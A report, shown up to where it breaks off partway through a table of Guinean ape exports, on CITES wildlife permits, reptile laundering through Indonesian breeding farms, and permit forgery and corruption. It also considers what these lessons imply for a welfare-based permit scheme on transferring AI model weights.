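# Permit fraud and captive-breeding laundering in the wildlife trade, and what they imply for permits on moving AI models

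## What does a wildlife trade permit do, and why would anyone want one for AI models?

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973) is the treaty governments use to control cross-border trade in threatened animals and plants. It has been in force since 1975 and works mainly through documents. A listed animal may normally leave a country only with a permit from that country's authorities. Traders get around this by declaring wild-caught animals as captive-bred, forging or altering permits, or buying them from officials. Customs officers often cannot tell, even though the goods are visible, bulky and slow to breed. In *Permits and certificates*, the standing CITES resolution on these documents, the member countries record that fraudulent use of false permits is growing.

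An AI model is a set of computer files, so copying it costs almost nothing, requires no physical shipment, and leaves the original in place. There are still reasons to want official permission before a model passes to a new holder, including the possibility that some AI systems are, or will become, able to suffer. Fifty years of wildlife permits offer some evidence of how such a scheme might work. A web search that did not cover preprint archives found no work developing CITES as a template for AI, and the comparison is this report's own.

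### The findings behind a permit

CITES sorts species into three lists, called appendices. Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect, and it almost entirely bans commercial trade in wild specimens. Appendix II covers species that could become threatened if trade went uncontrolled, plus others, such as lookalikes, that must be controlled to protect them. Appendix III covers species that one country protects at home and wants other countries' help in controlling. The US government puts the total at about 40,900 species, most of them plants. UNODC, the United Nations drugs and crime office, reported in 2019 that more than 95% of the listings were in Appendix II, so the typical CITES shipment is a lawful commercial one with the right paperwork.

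Each member country appoints a Management Authority, which issues permits, and a Scientific Authority, which advises on how trade affects the species. Before an animal from Appendix I or II can be exported, the Scientific Authority must advise that the export will not harm the species' survival (a "non-detriment finding"). The Management Authority must be satisfied that nobody broke national wildlife law in obtaining the animal (a "legal acquisition finding"), and that a live animal will travel without injury or cruelty. The treaty uses the word "satisfied" but does not specify what evidence an authority needs.

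For Appendix I species, the importing country must also issue a permit, and the exporting country must know that this permit exists before it issues its own. The importing country's Scientific Authority must advise that the purpose of the import will not harm the species, and be satisfied that whoever receives a live animal is "suitably equipped to house and care for it". Its Management Authority must be satisfied that the use is not primarily commercial. Lyman (2026), in *Reflections on CITES at 50*, argues that the importing country's finding on harm is a separate inquiry from the exporter's, and must consider whether use of the animal in the importing country will feed demand or illegal trade. Lyman, who teaches wildlife law at Lewis & Clark Law School, thinks governments have rarely given the provision the attention it deserves.

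The treaty does not require an import permit for Appendix II species. The importing country only has to see the exporting country's document, so the exporting government makes all the findings. Some countries require import permits anyway, which the treaty allows.

### Origin codes and the captive-bred exemption

Every permit carries a letter for where the specimen came from. There are eleven of these origin codes, and five of them matter here.

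| Code | Where the animal came from | Effect on trade |
|---|---|---|
| W | The wild | The full rules of its appendix apply |
| R | The wild, as an egg or juvenile with very little chance of reaching adulthood, then reared in a controlled environment | No captive-bred exemption |
| F | Birth in captivity, in circumstances that fall short of the CITES definition of "bred in captivity" | No captive-bred exemption |
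| C | Captive breeding that meets the CITES definition | A certificate of captive breeding can replace the usual permits |
| D | Commercial captive breeding of an Appendix I species, at an operation on the CITES register | The lighter Appendix II rules apply |

*Guide to the application of CITES source codes* (Lyons, Natusch and Jenkins, 2024) reduces the choice of letter to a series of yes-or-no questions for officials. Most of the questions that separate C from F are about whether the parents mated in a controlled environment, and whether the breeder founded the stock lawfully and has maintained it with little or no addition from the wild. Two chicks hatched in neighbouring cages can therefore get different letters, even though nobody could tell by looking which chick should get which. If the species is in Appendix I and the breeder is selling, the last question is whether the farm is on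 the CITES register. If it is not, under the guide the export should not proceed.

The letters matter commercially because Article VII of the treaty relaxes the rules for captive-bred animals, in two ways.

Paragraph 4 treats Appendix I animals bred for commercial purposes as if they belonged to Appendix II. The exporting country still has to make its findings, but none of the requirements on the importing side apply: the import permit, the bar on primarily commercial use, and the check that the recipient can look after the animal.

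Paragraph 5 goes further by letting the exporting country's Management Authority issue a certificate if it is satisfied that an animal was bred in captivity. Other countries must accept this certificate in place of any of the normal permits, and the Scientific Authority no longer has to advise on each shipment. As a result, according to CITES's *Specimens of animal species bred in captivity*, an Appendix I animal bred for non-commercial purposes can enter another country without an import permit even when the importer's purpose is commercial.

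The exemption is reasonable enough, since breeding a parrot on a farm takes nothing out of the forest. But it makes a large commercial advantage depend on the animal's origin, and the people best placed to know that origin are the ones who gain from the exemption. In the same resolution, the members express concern that much of the trade in animals declared as captive-bred still breaks the treaty's rules and may be harming wild populations. Under a decision by CITES (2025), the Secretariat is to examine the rules for specimens "not of wild source" further if outside funding can be found.

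### One grey parrot, from breeder to buyer

The African grey parrot is subject to the strictest form of the permit procedure. CITES members voted in 2016 to move the species to Appendix I. The move ended international commercial trade in wild-caught birds and limited trade in captive-bred ones to those from registered facilities, according to Mongabay's *International trade in African grey parrots banned* (2016). South Africa is the largest supplier of captive-bred greys and has more than 400 parrot farms of all kinds, according to Daily Maverick (2024).

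Before the egg is laid, the breeder applies to join the register, using a form like the one in CITES's *Sample application form*. The breeder must give the identification number of each parent bird and prove that they acquired the parents legally, with evidence such as dated capture permits, receipts or earlier CITES documents. They must also show either that the farm has already bred two generations, or that it uses methods like those that have produced a second generation elsewhere. The form also covers deaths, annual output, the number of females producing young, how the farm marks its birds, and how the Management Authority will inspect the farm and look for birds that should not be there.

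South Africa's Management Authority, consulting its Scientific Authority, decides whether the farm qualifies. It then sends the file to the CITES Secretariat, which mainly checks that the required information is there. The Secretariat notifies all member countries, and the farm joins the register after 90 days unless one of them sends a documented objection.

This review cannot always establish that a farm's parent animals were legally acquired, as a routine notice from February 2017 shows. In CITES's *Registration of operations that breed Appendix-I animal species in captivity* (2017), the Secretariat put forward four South African grey parrot farms whose stock was partly imported and partly bought from other local breeders. The permits in the file did not identify individual birds by their markings, so the Secretariat noted that it could not be certain the documents proved the parent birds'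 legal origin. It accepted the South African authority's assurance that they met the requirements. Nobody alleged any wrongdoing. In CITES's *Registration of operations that breed Appendix-I animal species in captivity* (2022), the Secretariat again accepted the national authority's assurance for two more farms, whose stock came from registered breeding facilities in South Africa. For farms like these, proof that the parents are legal depends on earlier registrations and the evidence behind them.

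After the chick hatches, the breeder fits a closed band on its leg and enters the number in the farm's records. Usually no official is present, so the breeder is the only witness to the hatching that the rest of the procedure certifies.

When a foreign buyer appears, the exporter applies for an export permit with code D. The Scientific Authority advises that the sale will not harm the species, and the Management Authority certifies legal origin. The permit lists the species, the band number, the farm's registration number and the names of both traders, and is valid for one consignment within six months. Officials largely decide for themselves how closely to check an application. Lyons and colleagues suggest that they ask whether anyone has inspected the farm, and whether its breeding adults could produce as many animals as it claims.

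An inspector at the airport, often from customs, should check the shipment and endorse the permit with a stamp, a signature and the number of birds. The CITES resolution on permits treats inspection before departure as essential for live animals. The endorsement certifies how many birds left but adds no evidence of where they hatched.

On arrival, another officer compares the bird with the permit. The US government describes permits as a means for port officials to "quickly verify that CITES specimens are properly documented", and the officer can do that. But a bird caught in a forest in the Congo basin and fitted with a farm's band can still match the species and band number on a genuine permit. An officer who doubts a permit can seek confirmation from the exporting country, which should answer within 15 days, or 30 at most. The resolution also urges members to check with the Secretariat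 before they let in live Appendix I animals declared as captive-bred. Both checks are good at exposing forged permits but much weaker against a genuine permit based on a false declaration, because the answer comes from the authority that believed the declaration or from a register that relies on information from that authority.

The importing country's Management Authority then cancels the permit and keeps it. The buyer has a banded parrot and perhaps a photocopy of the permit, but no independent way to learn where the bird hatched.

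### Model weights and hosted access

Engineers build a modern AI model by setting up a training process that adjusts numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions for current systems. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the weights essentially the "knowledge" of the model. They are stored as files, which matters for control because anyone who has the files and suitable hardware can run the model without retraining it.

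A developer can let other people use a model in two ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends a request over the network and gets a reply, and the provider can monitor use, change the model, cut off a customer or shut the service down. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them has a complete working model that runs without the developer's knowledge or help. If the developer later takes the files down, every copy already made keeps working.

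Only the second of these moves the weights, so a transfer permit would apply to publication, private handovers and sales, but largely not to hosted use. American export law may draw a similar line. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, recent regulations suggest that a company does not "release" a model to foreign nationals by letting them use it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that a US rule of January 2025 would have extended export controls to the weights themselves.

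### Why control who holds a model?

Most arguments for keeping weights from spreading are about people misusing a model, but the welfare argument is that people might mistreat the model itself.

The case for permits on AI models starts from uncertainty about whether they are conscious. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a computer running the right sort of program could be conscious, and that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. If a model is conscious and its experiences can be good or bad for it, its welfare depends on whoever holds the weights, because the holder decides what it spends its time on, whether to alter it, how many copies to run and for how long. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, so a single holder with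 one set of files and a lot of hardware could be responsible for a great deal of suffering.

It would also be very hard for outsiders to notice. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people could create, imprison, copy and mistreat digital minds invisibly, inside a privately owned computer, and they suggest that something like child protection services may be needed. They add that pirating such software could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They offer all these ideas very tentatively.

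The case for a permit depends on the fact that nobody can recall a released copy. While one company holds the weights, a mistake about the model's moral status is at least partly correctable, because if good evidence of sentience turns up in five years, a regulator knows which company to contact. After a public release there could be thousands of holders, many of them unknown. So the case for a permit is strongest before the first release and much weaker afterwards.

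*Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay in favour of legal protection by the state, argues that digital minds will be cheap to copy but may be expensive to protect, and that a government can protect only as many as it can monitor. The essay also warns that competition between companies will weaken any protections that cost money, and that companies may adjust a model to seem happy without making it any happier. That last warning applies to a permit scheme because much of the evidence about a model's treatment would come from the applicant.

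There are good objections to limiting who holds a model's weights. The limit helps the model only if the holders treat it well, and the developer may be the one who overworks it, retrains it against its preferences or deletes it. An open release would at least let people who care about the model keep running it. This objection is stronger against a permit that only limits the number of holders than against one that sets conditions for them, including the original developer. Deletion, unlike most mistreatment by a known holder, looks as irreversible as release, but a developer can avoid it by storing the weights. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving early systems partly so that people can compensate them later. Restricting downloads also means that users lose some privacy and depend on the few companies that host models.

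The objection about timing has more support. Between February and April 2026, 29 specialists gave interviews on how society should govern digital minds. Almost all of them opposed legislation for now. A few had mixed views, several of whom favoured narrow legal steps, and one supported legislation of some kind. The interviewers had picked people whose work bears on the subject and who were therefore inclined to take AI welfare seriously, so indifference doesn't explain their caution. All 27 who discussed US state bills that would deny AI systems legal personhood also had concerns about those bills. The specialists preferred quiet institution-building, and all 25 who discussed international coordination among experts thought it a good idea. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that such governance should exist someday, and deliberately leaves the starting date open.

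On that evidence, a welfare permit for AI models is worth studying in advance, but there is very little expert support for enacting one today. The study has to start from the fact that CITES was built to protect species. Its central finding, that an export will not deplete the wild population, has no obvious counterpart for AI models, because a transfer copies the model and leaves the original in place. The provision closest to the welfare argument is a minor one about whether the recipient is equipped to house and care for a live animal. CITES applies it only to Appendix I species, and drops it once the exporting country accepts that the animal was bred in captivity for sale. An AI scheme would have to make that check central. If it also treated some models more leniently because of their origin, an official would have to certify that origin from the developer's records, much as a Management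 Authority relies on the breeder's.

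## How does a wild-caught animal become captive-bred on paper?

To sell a wild-caught animal as captive-bred, a trader usually needs a licensed farm that is willing to say it bred the animal. That claim allows the animal to travel on a genuine permit.

### What the definition asks for

An animal counts as "bred in captivity" under CITES rules only if it meets all five conditions below. CITES members adopted this definition in 1997, in Resolution Conf. 10.16. The right-hand column is an inference from the wording of the conditions and from what inspectors have managed to see on farms.

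| Condition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The animal was born in a "controlled environment", with boundaries that keep animals, eggs and sperm from getting in or out | Whether the farm has such enclosures, but not whether this animal was born in one |
| Its parents mated there | Very little. A DNA test can show who the parents are, but not where they mated |
| The farm founded its breeding stock legally and without harming the wild population | Permits and receipts, if they identify individual animals |
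| The farm has since added wild animals only occasionally, and for approved reasons | Changes in the stock between visits, if the animals carry marks |
| The stock has produced a second generation in captivity, or the farm uses methods shown to do so reliably | Farm records, the staff's knowledge, and other breeders' experience with the species |

The exporting country's own authorities judge the last three conditions, and two of those are less strict than they seem. Farms may add wild animals to prevent inbreeding, to find a place for confiscated animals and, "exceptionally, for use as breeding stock", so a wild-caught snake in a breeding cage doesn't prove fraud. The second-generation condition applies to the farm's stock and methods, so the offspring of two wild-caught parents can still qualify for code C. Indonesia, where much of the research on laundering comes from, has a stricter law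 that allows the sale of nationally protected species only from the second captive generation onwards (Nijman and Shepherd 2009, *Wildlife trade from ASEAN to the EU*).

The mating condition is the hardest to police. If a farm buys a pregnant wild snake, she will lay her eggs in an enclosure, and an inspector may watch them hatch. The young still do not count as captive-bred, because their parents mated in the wild.

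CITES members revised the text in 2022, producing the version now in force. The draft put to them, CITES (2022), kept all five conditions and proposed defining each captive generation by where it was conceived, instead of the vaguer "produced". It also proposed softening the members' concern about rule-breaking in this trade by changing "much trade" to "some instances".

### From the forest to code C

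The best-documented case is the green python, a tree snake from New Guinea and northern Australia that hatches bright yellow or red and later turns green. Collectors pay well for it. The species is in Appendix II, so the treaty itself would allow trade in wild specimens, but Indonesian law does not. As of 2015, Indonesia was the only country with wild green pythons that allowed exports, and it allowed them only for captive-bred snakes, according to Waller and Lichtschein (2015) in *An assessment of the impact of the pet trade*, a case study submitted to CITES. Every lawful export therefore needs code C.

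Villagers catch most green pythons by chance, while in the forest for other reasons. Nobody has found a way to trap the snakes or to collect many of them quickly. The villagers sell to a local collector or directly to a trader in a provincial town, who ships the snakes west to a breeding farm in Jakarta. According to *The Python Laundry* (Malakoff, 2011), traders told researchers that foreign buyers often picked out wild snakes in person before the farm laundered them.

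The farm then has to account for the snake. Indonesian reptile breeders must send the forestry ministry a monthly report listing how many parent animals and new offspring they have of each species. A farm can enter the wild snake as one of its own young, or report breeding stock it does not have, so that later exports look plausible. Young animals are convenient because they pass as this year's hatchlings, but larger ones can pass as unsold stock from last year.

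The exporter declares the snake under code C. The Management Authority, which has the farm's reports on file, issues a permit, and officials abroad normally accept it. According to the researchers Mongabay quotes, some of the dealers who receive the snakes know they are wild, while others probably believe the exporter.

Collectors of Boelen's python, another New Guinea snake, look for wild females brooding their eggs, wait for the eggs to hatch, and take the young. Exporters then declare the young as captive-bred when the correct code would be R. Jakarta dealers told Nijman and Shepherd that some exporters who have no licence to breed a species use permits that other dealers obtained for it. They also said that exporters subject to a European Union import ban commonly send their animals through a company the ban doesn't cover.

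### Why it pays

Suppose that raising one saleable animal costs a farm *b*, and that a wild one costs *w*, including delivery. Let *q* be the chance that the authorities catch the farm, and *L* what it loses if they do. Both animals sell for the same price, because the buyer cannot tell them apart, so laundering pays whenever

*w* + *qL* < *b*.

Nijman and Shepherd judged the chance of detection to be extremely low, so the comparison between *w* and *b* matters most. Dealers told them that buying wild reptiles was easier and much cheaper than breeding them. The cost of breeding includes housing, food, skilled staff, animals that die, and the years before the first sale.

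Few published figures compare the costs of captive breeding and wild capture, but prices and biology give some idea. For *Economics, life history and international trade data for seven turtle species* (2020), Andersen, Staerk and colleagues interviewed the owners of four turtle businesses in Indonesia and Malaysia in 2019. The Indonesian owners reported selling spiny turtles as pets for $40 to $125 each. Spiny turtles take about ten years to mature, and Nijman and Shepherd cite a captive female that laid ten eggs in five years. At that rate, a farm would feed a female for a decade and then earn $80 to $250 a year from her, before costs, even if every egg became a turtle that sold. At the theoretical maximum of nine eggs a year, it would earn $360 to $1,125 a year, but only after the same ten-year wait, which catching a wild adult avoids.

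The Indonesian businesses sold the Southeast Asian box turtle as a pet for $10 to $16, which leaves even less room to recover the cost of breeding. CITES trade records for Indonesia and Malaysia from 2000 to 2015 show 877,284 live box turtles declared as wild and 26,502 as captive-bred. The records contain little evidence that farms could have replaced the wild trade. The Indonesian breeders whom Andersen and colleagues visited also exported wild-caught turtles of the same species, which they could do lawfully under a quota. The same business therefore handled both wild and farmed turtles, with little besides its records to tell them apart.

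Tightening the rules on wild animals makes code C more valuable. Some dealers told TRAFFIC, the wildlife trade monitoring group that published Nijman and Shepherd's report, that they welcomed it when Indonesia gave a valuable species full protection. Harvest and export quotas for wild animals then no longer applied, so the dealers could export as many as they liked by declaring them captive-bred. The spiny turtle shows a similar pattern. The European Union suspended imports of wild-caught spiny turtles from Indonesia in April 2006, and that year Indonesia exported 192 declared as captive-bred, including 40 to France. Only one licensed company claimed to breed the species, and inspectors found no spiny turtles there and nowhere to breed them.

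### The green python study

For *Wildlife laundering through breeding farms* (2011), Lyons and Natusch made repeated visits to animal traders in three provinces of eastern Indonesia (Papua, West Papua and Maluku). From August 2009 to April 2011 they counted 4,227 illegally collected wild green pythons. They also followed snakes from the point of capture to breeding farms in Jakarta, which is the most direct evidence of laundering in any of this research. Mongabay's *Indonesia remains epicenter for illegal wildlife trade in reptiles and amphibians* (2012) reports that Indonesia told a CITES workshop in 2011 that there was no illegal trade in its snakes.

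The researchers could not watch every trader all year, so they combined their counts with the traders' estimates of how many snakes they collected each month. Waller and Lichtschein give the figures by site.

| Site | Traders | Visits | Snakes counted | Estimated collection per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biak Island | 1 | 25 | 3,831 | 2,841 |
| Vogelkop and Raja Ampat | 6 | 31 | 176 | 1,104 |
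| Aru Islands | 1 | 2 | 123 | 804 |
| Jayapura | 3 | 15 | 70 | 480 |
| Merauke | 2 | 21 | 29 | 108 |

The last column adds up to 5,337 snakes a year. Lyons and Natusch concluded from this that at least 80% of the green pythons Indonesia exported were illegally caught in the wild.

That percentage assumes that the traders' estimates are about right, although a single trader on Biak supplied more than half of the total. It also assumes that the snakes survived and left the country, but the researchers saw hundreds that were malnourished, diseased or dead. If 5,337 snakes are 80% of exports, Indonesia was exporting about 6,700 a year. Waller and Lichtschein used importing countries' records to estimate the trade at only about 4,000 a year, and think that higher export figures probably reflect unfilled quotas. If they are right, traders were collecting more wild snakes than the whole world imported.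 This could mean that many snakes died or stayed in Indonesia, or that the traders' estimates were too high.

A rougher check avoids the extrapolation by using only the snakes that the researchers counted in person. These come to about 2,400 a year, or 60% of 4,000, if the researchers counted none twice and nearly all reached a foreign buyer. But they will also have missed snakes that passed through between visits. So it is fairly safe to say that a large share of these "captive-bred" pythons came from the forest, but the 80% figure is much less certain.

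The study found signs of damage on some islands. On Biak, the share of adults in the catch fell from 37% in 2009 to 21% in 2011, and the trader there said the snakes had become scarcer over ten years. Waller and Lichtschein, however, point out that a younger catch does not prove the harvest is unsustainable, and they think the trade did not threaten the species as a whole, which is widespread.

#### Eggshells as proof of birth

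As a remedy, Lyons and Natusch proposed that farms keep the shell of every egg that hatched and send one with each exported snake as evidence that it hatched there. To test this, they examined 139 eggshells from five python species and found that green python eggs have a distinctive size and shape, which an official with a reference guide could learn to recognise. The scheme would cost little, and it would stop a farm from exporting more green pythons than it had eggshells.

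A shell proves that an egg hatched, but not where the parents mated. Pernetta (2012), in *Effective and sustainable farming of green pythons requires a sound chain of custody*, a reply to the study, points out that farms could get genuine shells by buying pregnant wild females and letting them lay. Collectors who now take whatever snakes they find would then have a reason to target breeding females, whose loss harms a wild population most. A shell also doesn't identify the snake that hatched from it, so a farm could pair the shell of a hatchling that died with a young snake from the forest.

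Pernetta instead proposed using DNA tests to match each snake to registered parents, a method he called foolproof. It would catch the pregnant-female trick if the father was a wild snake whose DNA was not on file, but it would require samples from the whole breeding stock and a laboratory to compare them. Four years after their original study, Lyons and Natusch reviewed eight methods, including eggshells, in *Methodologies for differentiating between wild and captive-bred CITES-listed snakes* (2015). They judged breeding colour forms that do not occur in the wild to be the most reliable and practical method. It works well for the farms that do it, but it doesn't serve customers who want a snake that looks like a wild one.

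### Could the farm have bred that many?

A regulator who can't establish where one animal was born may still be able to show that the total a farm declares is impossible. The most a farm can produce in a year is roughly its number of breeding females, times clutches per female, times eggs per clutch, times the share of young that survive. If it declares many more animals than that, some came from somewhere else. A regulator might similarly check an AI developer's claims about which models it trained against the computing power it had.

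The test needs an honest count of the females, and in Indonesia the farms' own reports did not provide one. In 2006 a TRAFFIC researcher and forestry ministry staff visited ten registered reptile breeders. They looked for the animals, checked their health and enclosures, and asked staff how breeding worked. At a typical company, they found about a fifth of the animals listed in its latest monthly report. The reports were usually one or two months old, so sales since then could explain some of the gap, but hardly most of it. At six companies, the team found no animals of one or more reported species. Many reports were identical from month to month. Five companies claimed a total of 1,916 captive-bred frillneck lizards, but three had no frillneck lizards and two had no facilities for breeding them. Some staff admitted to laundering. Nijman and Shepherd concluded that at most three of the ten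 companies were run professionally and might really be breeding reptiles.

The emerald monitor, a green tree lizard, shows how the arithmetic works. The team found 97 of them at the farms that claimed to breed the species. A female lays at most about five eggs a year. TRAFFIC's *Examples of possible illegal trade in wild animals* puts the farms' maximum output at 315 young a year, which is what 63 females would produce if each laid five eggs and every egg became a lizard. If only 80% of the females breed and 80% of the young survive, the rates that Indonesia's own planners later used for many species, the figure drops:

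63 females × 80% breeding × 1 clutch × 5 eggs × 80% survival ≈ 202 lizards.

In 2006 Indonesia exported 661 emerald monitors as bred or born in captivity. To breed that many, the farms would have needed 133 females with no losses, or 207 under more realistic assumptions. Dealers told researchers that in practice nobody was breeding them.

One of the five species in the study, the Burmese python, passed. The farms had enough pythons to produce up to 340 young a year, and Indonesia exported 257. Those 257 weren't necessarily captive-bred, because a farm with real breeding stock can sell a few of its own young and fill the rest of its theoretical capacity with wild ones. The test is therefore much better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones.

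#### Indonesia's breeding quotas

Indonesia later adopted a form of this test. Its annual captive-breeding plan sets how many animals of each species registered farms may produce, using a formula meant to limit laundering. The 2016 plan allowed farms to produce 4,273,029 animals (Janssen and Chng, 2017, *Biological parameters used in setting captive-breeding quotas for Indonesia's breeding facilities*). About two thirds of these were tokay geckos, which sell so cheaply that breeding them in such numbers would probably lose money.

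The researchers kept the government's formula and replaced its figures for clutch size and breeding frequency with figures from scientific papers, breeders' magazines and species experts. They included results from zoos and private breeders, because many reptiles breed better in captivity than in the wild. Where the plan assumed the largest clutch on record, they used the average. Their calculation for the Timor python shows how much the choice of figures can change the result.

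| Timor python, 2016 | Government plan | Published biology |
|---|---|---|
| Females in the breeding stock | 60 | 60 |
| Share that breed each year | 80% | 80% |
| Clutches per year | 1 | 1 |
| Eggs per clutch | 20 | 4 to 8 |
| Share of young that survive | 80% | 80% |
| Share of survivors that the farm can use | 80% | 80% |
| New snakes | 614 | 123 to 246 |
| Left over from 2015 | 74 | 74 |
| Total available | 688 | 197 to 320 |

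The plan allowed 473 Timor pythons, which is fewer than 688 but well above anything the published clutch sizes would support. Janssen and Chng used the middle of the range, which gives 184 new snakes and 258 in all. At that estimate, the plan allowed 215 pythons that the farms could not have bred.

The plan's quotas exceeded the farms' calculated output for 21 mammal species, 38 reptile species and both frog species. For another 54 reptile species, the quota was lower than the farms could have produced. Some of the plan's inputs were plainly wrong. The red-eyed crocodile skink lays one egg at a time, but the plan assumed 5 to 12. The plan also allowed farms to produce 50 short-beaked echidnas, although American zoos, which had kept 119 echidnas over 108 years, had recorded 19 births, and only four of the young lived past 18 months.

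More accurate biological figures alone would not have fixed the plan. For 38 species, quotas exceeded what the government's own figures and formula allowed. When Janssen and Chng changed the inputs in a detailed spreadsheet for one farm, the quotas stayed the same because they came from a separate sheet of proposed production. The plan also set quotas of 20 earless monitor lizards and 1,995 box turtles, although no farm reported having breeding stock of either species. The government did not answer the researchers' request to explain the percentages in the formula.

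The study shows how many wild animals could have passed through the farms within official quotas, but it did not trace any animals, so it can't show how many did. Together with the empty cages of 2006 and the pythons that Lyons and Natusch followed to Jakarta, it makes a strong case that Indonesian farms have laundered reptiles on a large scale. It is harder to say how much they still do. Lyons and Natusch wrote in 2015 that Indonesia had a small number of large and highly sophisticated snake farms, and Andersen and colleagues found working turtle breeders there in 2019, although they visited only businesses that agreed to an interview.

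The problem extends beyond Indonesia. In *Wildlife farming*, Meeks, Morton and Edwards (2024) reviewed 103 studies and found 14 papers that documented laundering, covering 157 species. Trade records raise similar suspicions. For example, according to *Trading Animal Lives* (Macdonald, Harrington and colleagues, 2021), Thailand recorded imports of Indian star tortoises from Kazakhstan, which has no wild population of them and no record of importing any to breed from.

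### What crocodile farms did differently

Supporters of wildlife farming argue that it can protect wild animals by supplying the market more cheaply than poachers can. Crocodile farms are a fair test of this argument because they do breed their animals. Meeks and colleagues put the captive population of the Siamese crocodile at about 1.39 million, far more than survive in the wild, and report an estimate that captive-bred crocodile products earn $21.4 million a year in Southeast Asia. There are too few wild Siamese crocodiles for traders to have supplied that market by passing them off as farmed.

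Biology explains much of the difference. Crocodiles mature slowly, but they lay a reasonable number of eggs, and most of the young survive in captivity, whereas many would die in the wild. This lowers *b*, the cost of raising an animal for sale. Reticulated pythons suit farming for similar reasons, and farms in China and Vietnam made annual profits of about $23,000 to $240,000 from the snakes' skins, meat and gall bladders. Echidnas and spiny turtles offer farmers no comparable advantages.

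Even so, farmers preferred to restock with wild-caught crocodiles, which were cheaper and which they believed to be more fertile. Laos had no breeding farms of its own, but collecting for farms elsewhere in Asia devastated its wild population. The CITES definition forbids this kind of restocking, which happened even though the industry had no trouble breeding the species. Protecting the wild crocodiles would have required effective control over where the farms got their breeding animals.

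Another approach is ranching, in which farms openly take eggs or young from the wild and rear them, and the animals are traded under code R. It is best known from crocodiles and alligators, and CITES covers it separately in *Ranching and trade in ranched specimens of species transferred from Appendix I*. Ranchers have no need to lie about where the parents mated, so inspectors can concentrate on how many eggs or young they take.

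Waller and Lichtschein suggest something similar for green pythons. They say Indonesia could legalise a limited wild harvest, with size limits to protect the population and a levy to pay for managing it, or keep the ban and enforce it better, which they doubt would stop the collecting. But under a legal harvest, traders would have to sell legally caught pythons as wild, and many hobbyists prefer captive-bred snakes because they are healthier and easier to keep. Some traders might still declare wild snakes as captive-bred even if they no longer had to.

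## How are permits forged, altered or bought from officials?

Traders who launder animals through a farm need the authorities to believe a false claim about breeding. Others tamper with the permit itself or pay an official to sign one. *Addressing corruption in CITES documentation processes* (Outhwaite, 2020), written for TRAFFIC, sorts these methods into types, using a decade of TRAFFIC's reports and seizure records along with CITES's notices to members. Nobody knows how common the methods are, because most cases are never discovered. Between 2010 and May 2019, CITES issued nine notices that involved document abuse. Seven were about permits that might not be authentic and three were about lost or stolen permits, with one notice covering both.

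### Types of abuse and what stops them

Most of the safeguards below come from CITES rules or Outhwaite's recommendations. The judgements about what they would miss are inferences from the cases in this section.

| Abuse | What would stop it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| False information on a genuine permit | Evidence from someone other than the applicant, such as a farm inspection | Security paper, or confirmation from an issuer who believed the applicant |
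| Alteration after issue | Comparing the permit with the issuer's copy | Checking the stamp and signature, which are real |
| Counterfeit permit | Asking the issuer whether it issued that number | A visual check, if the forgery is good |
| Reuse of an old permit | Stamping and collecting every permit at the border, or an electronic record that marks it as used | Asking the issuer whether the permit is genuine, because it is |
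| Use of stolen blank permits | Prompt warnings about missing serial numbers, and sample signatures to compare | Security paper, because the blanks are printed on it |
| Payment to an official | Prosecution, and checks by people the official does not control | Any feature of the document, or confirmation from the official's own office |

Some counterfeit permits are convincing. In 2009, exporters sent five Marco Polo sheep trophies and two markhor trophies from Tajikistan to Russia on false permits that at first aroused no suspicion. The fraud emerged only when someone compared the permits with the details that Russia's Management Authority had on file. Cambodia's authority confirmed that it had issued no export permits for Siamese rosewood since the tree's listing in 2013. But Vietnam recorded importing more than 8,200 cubic metres of it from Cambodia between 2013 and 2015, presumably on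 counterfeit permits that a single enquiry to Cambodia would have exposed.

Altered permits are harder to spot because they start out genuine. In 2016 the CITES Secretariat examined a permit from the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 200 wild grey parrots bound for Thailand. The permit appeared to have originally been for 100 red-fronted parrots, a less strictly protected species. Congolese authorities investigated with the help of a regional task force, and the police arrested an employee of the country's Management Authority.

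Reuse depends on customs officers failing to stamp or collect the permit. Importers of South African rhino horn into Vietnam declared it only if customs inspected them. Otherwise, they kept the permit and reused it until it expired. Outhwaite cites a calculation that 74% of South Africa's rhino horn exports to Vietnam went undeclared on arrival. Karl Ammann's *The CITES Permitting System and the Illegal Trade in Wildlife* (2021) describes dealers reusing permits for Congolese grey parrots in the same way. A South African importer told Ammann, a longtime Swiss campaigner against the ape trade, that nobody stamped the parrot permits on export or import. Dealers sent them back to Kinshasa and sometimes used one permit for three shipments in six months. None of the more than 100 permits that Ammann collected, mostly from traders, had the required customs endorsement.

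Besides selling false permits, officials can demand bribes for permits that applicants should get anyway, and slow procedures give them more opportunity to do so. Ammann says that his team had to pay $5,000, through a lawyer, for a permit to move three confiscated chimpanzees from the Congo to a sanctuary in Zambia, and that the permit covered only two of them.

### The apes that Guinea sent to China

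Between 2007 and 2011, exporters in Guinea, West Africa, sent chimpanzees and gorillas to Chinese zoos and safari parks on permits that declared them captive-bred. Guinea had no known facility that bred apes, and gorillas do not live in the wild there.

Some of the paperwork looks odd even without that knowledge. Dialogue Earth's *Chinese mining fuels trade in Guinea's apes* gives the number of a Chinese import permit for eight "captive-bred" chimpanzees that went to Shanghai Wildlife Park in 2011. The exporter, Birds Breeding Farm, was registered in Kinshasa, which is not in the country that exported the apes.

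Sources disagree about how many apes left. The lowest total, 100 chimpanzees, comes from Pick-upau's *Apes Swing into CITES*, which repeats NGO counts of 2, 8, 29 and 61 for the four years from 2007. Mongabay's *China and Guinea* (2019) quotes Ammann's figure for officially reported exports. Higher totals appear in Ammann's report, in the campaign group Free the Apes' *Presidential pardon* (2017), and in a 2015 press release from the UN-backed Great Apes Survival Partnership (GRASP), which Mongabay quotes.

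| Who gives the count | Period | Chimpanzees | Gorillas |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGOs, via Pick-upau | 2007–2010 | 100 | 10 |
| Official reports, as Ammann cites them in Mongabay | 2007–2011 | At least 104 | 10 |
| Free the Apes | 2007–2012 | Over 130 | Possibly 10 |
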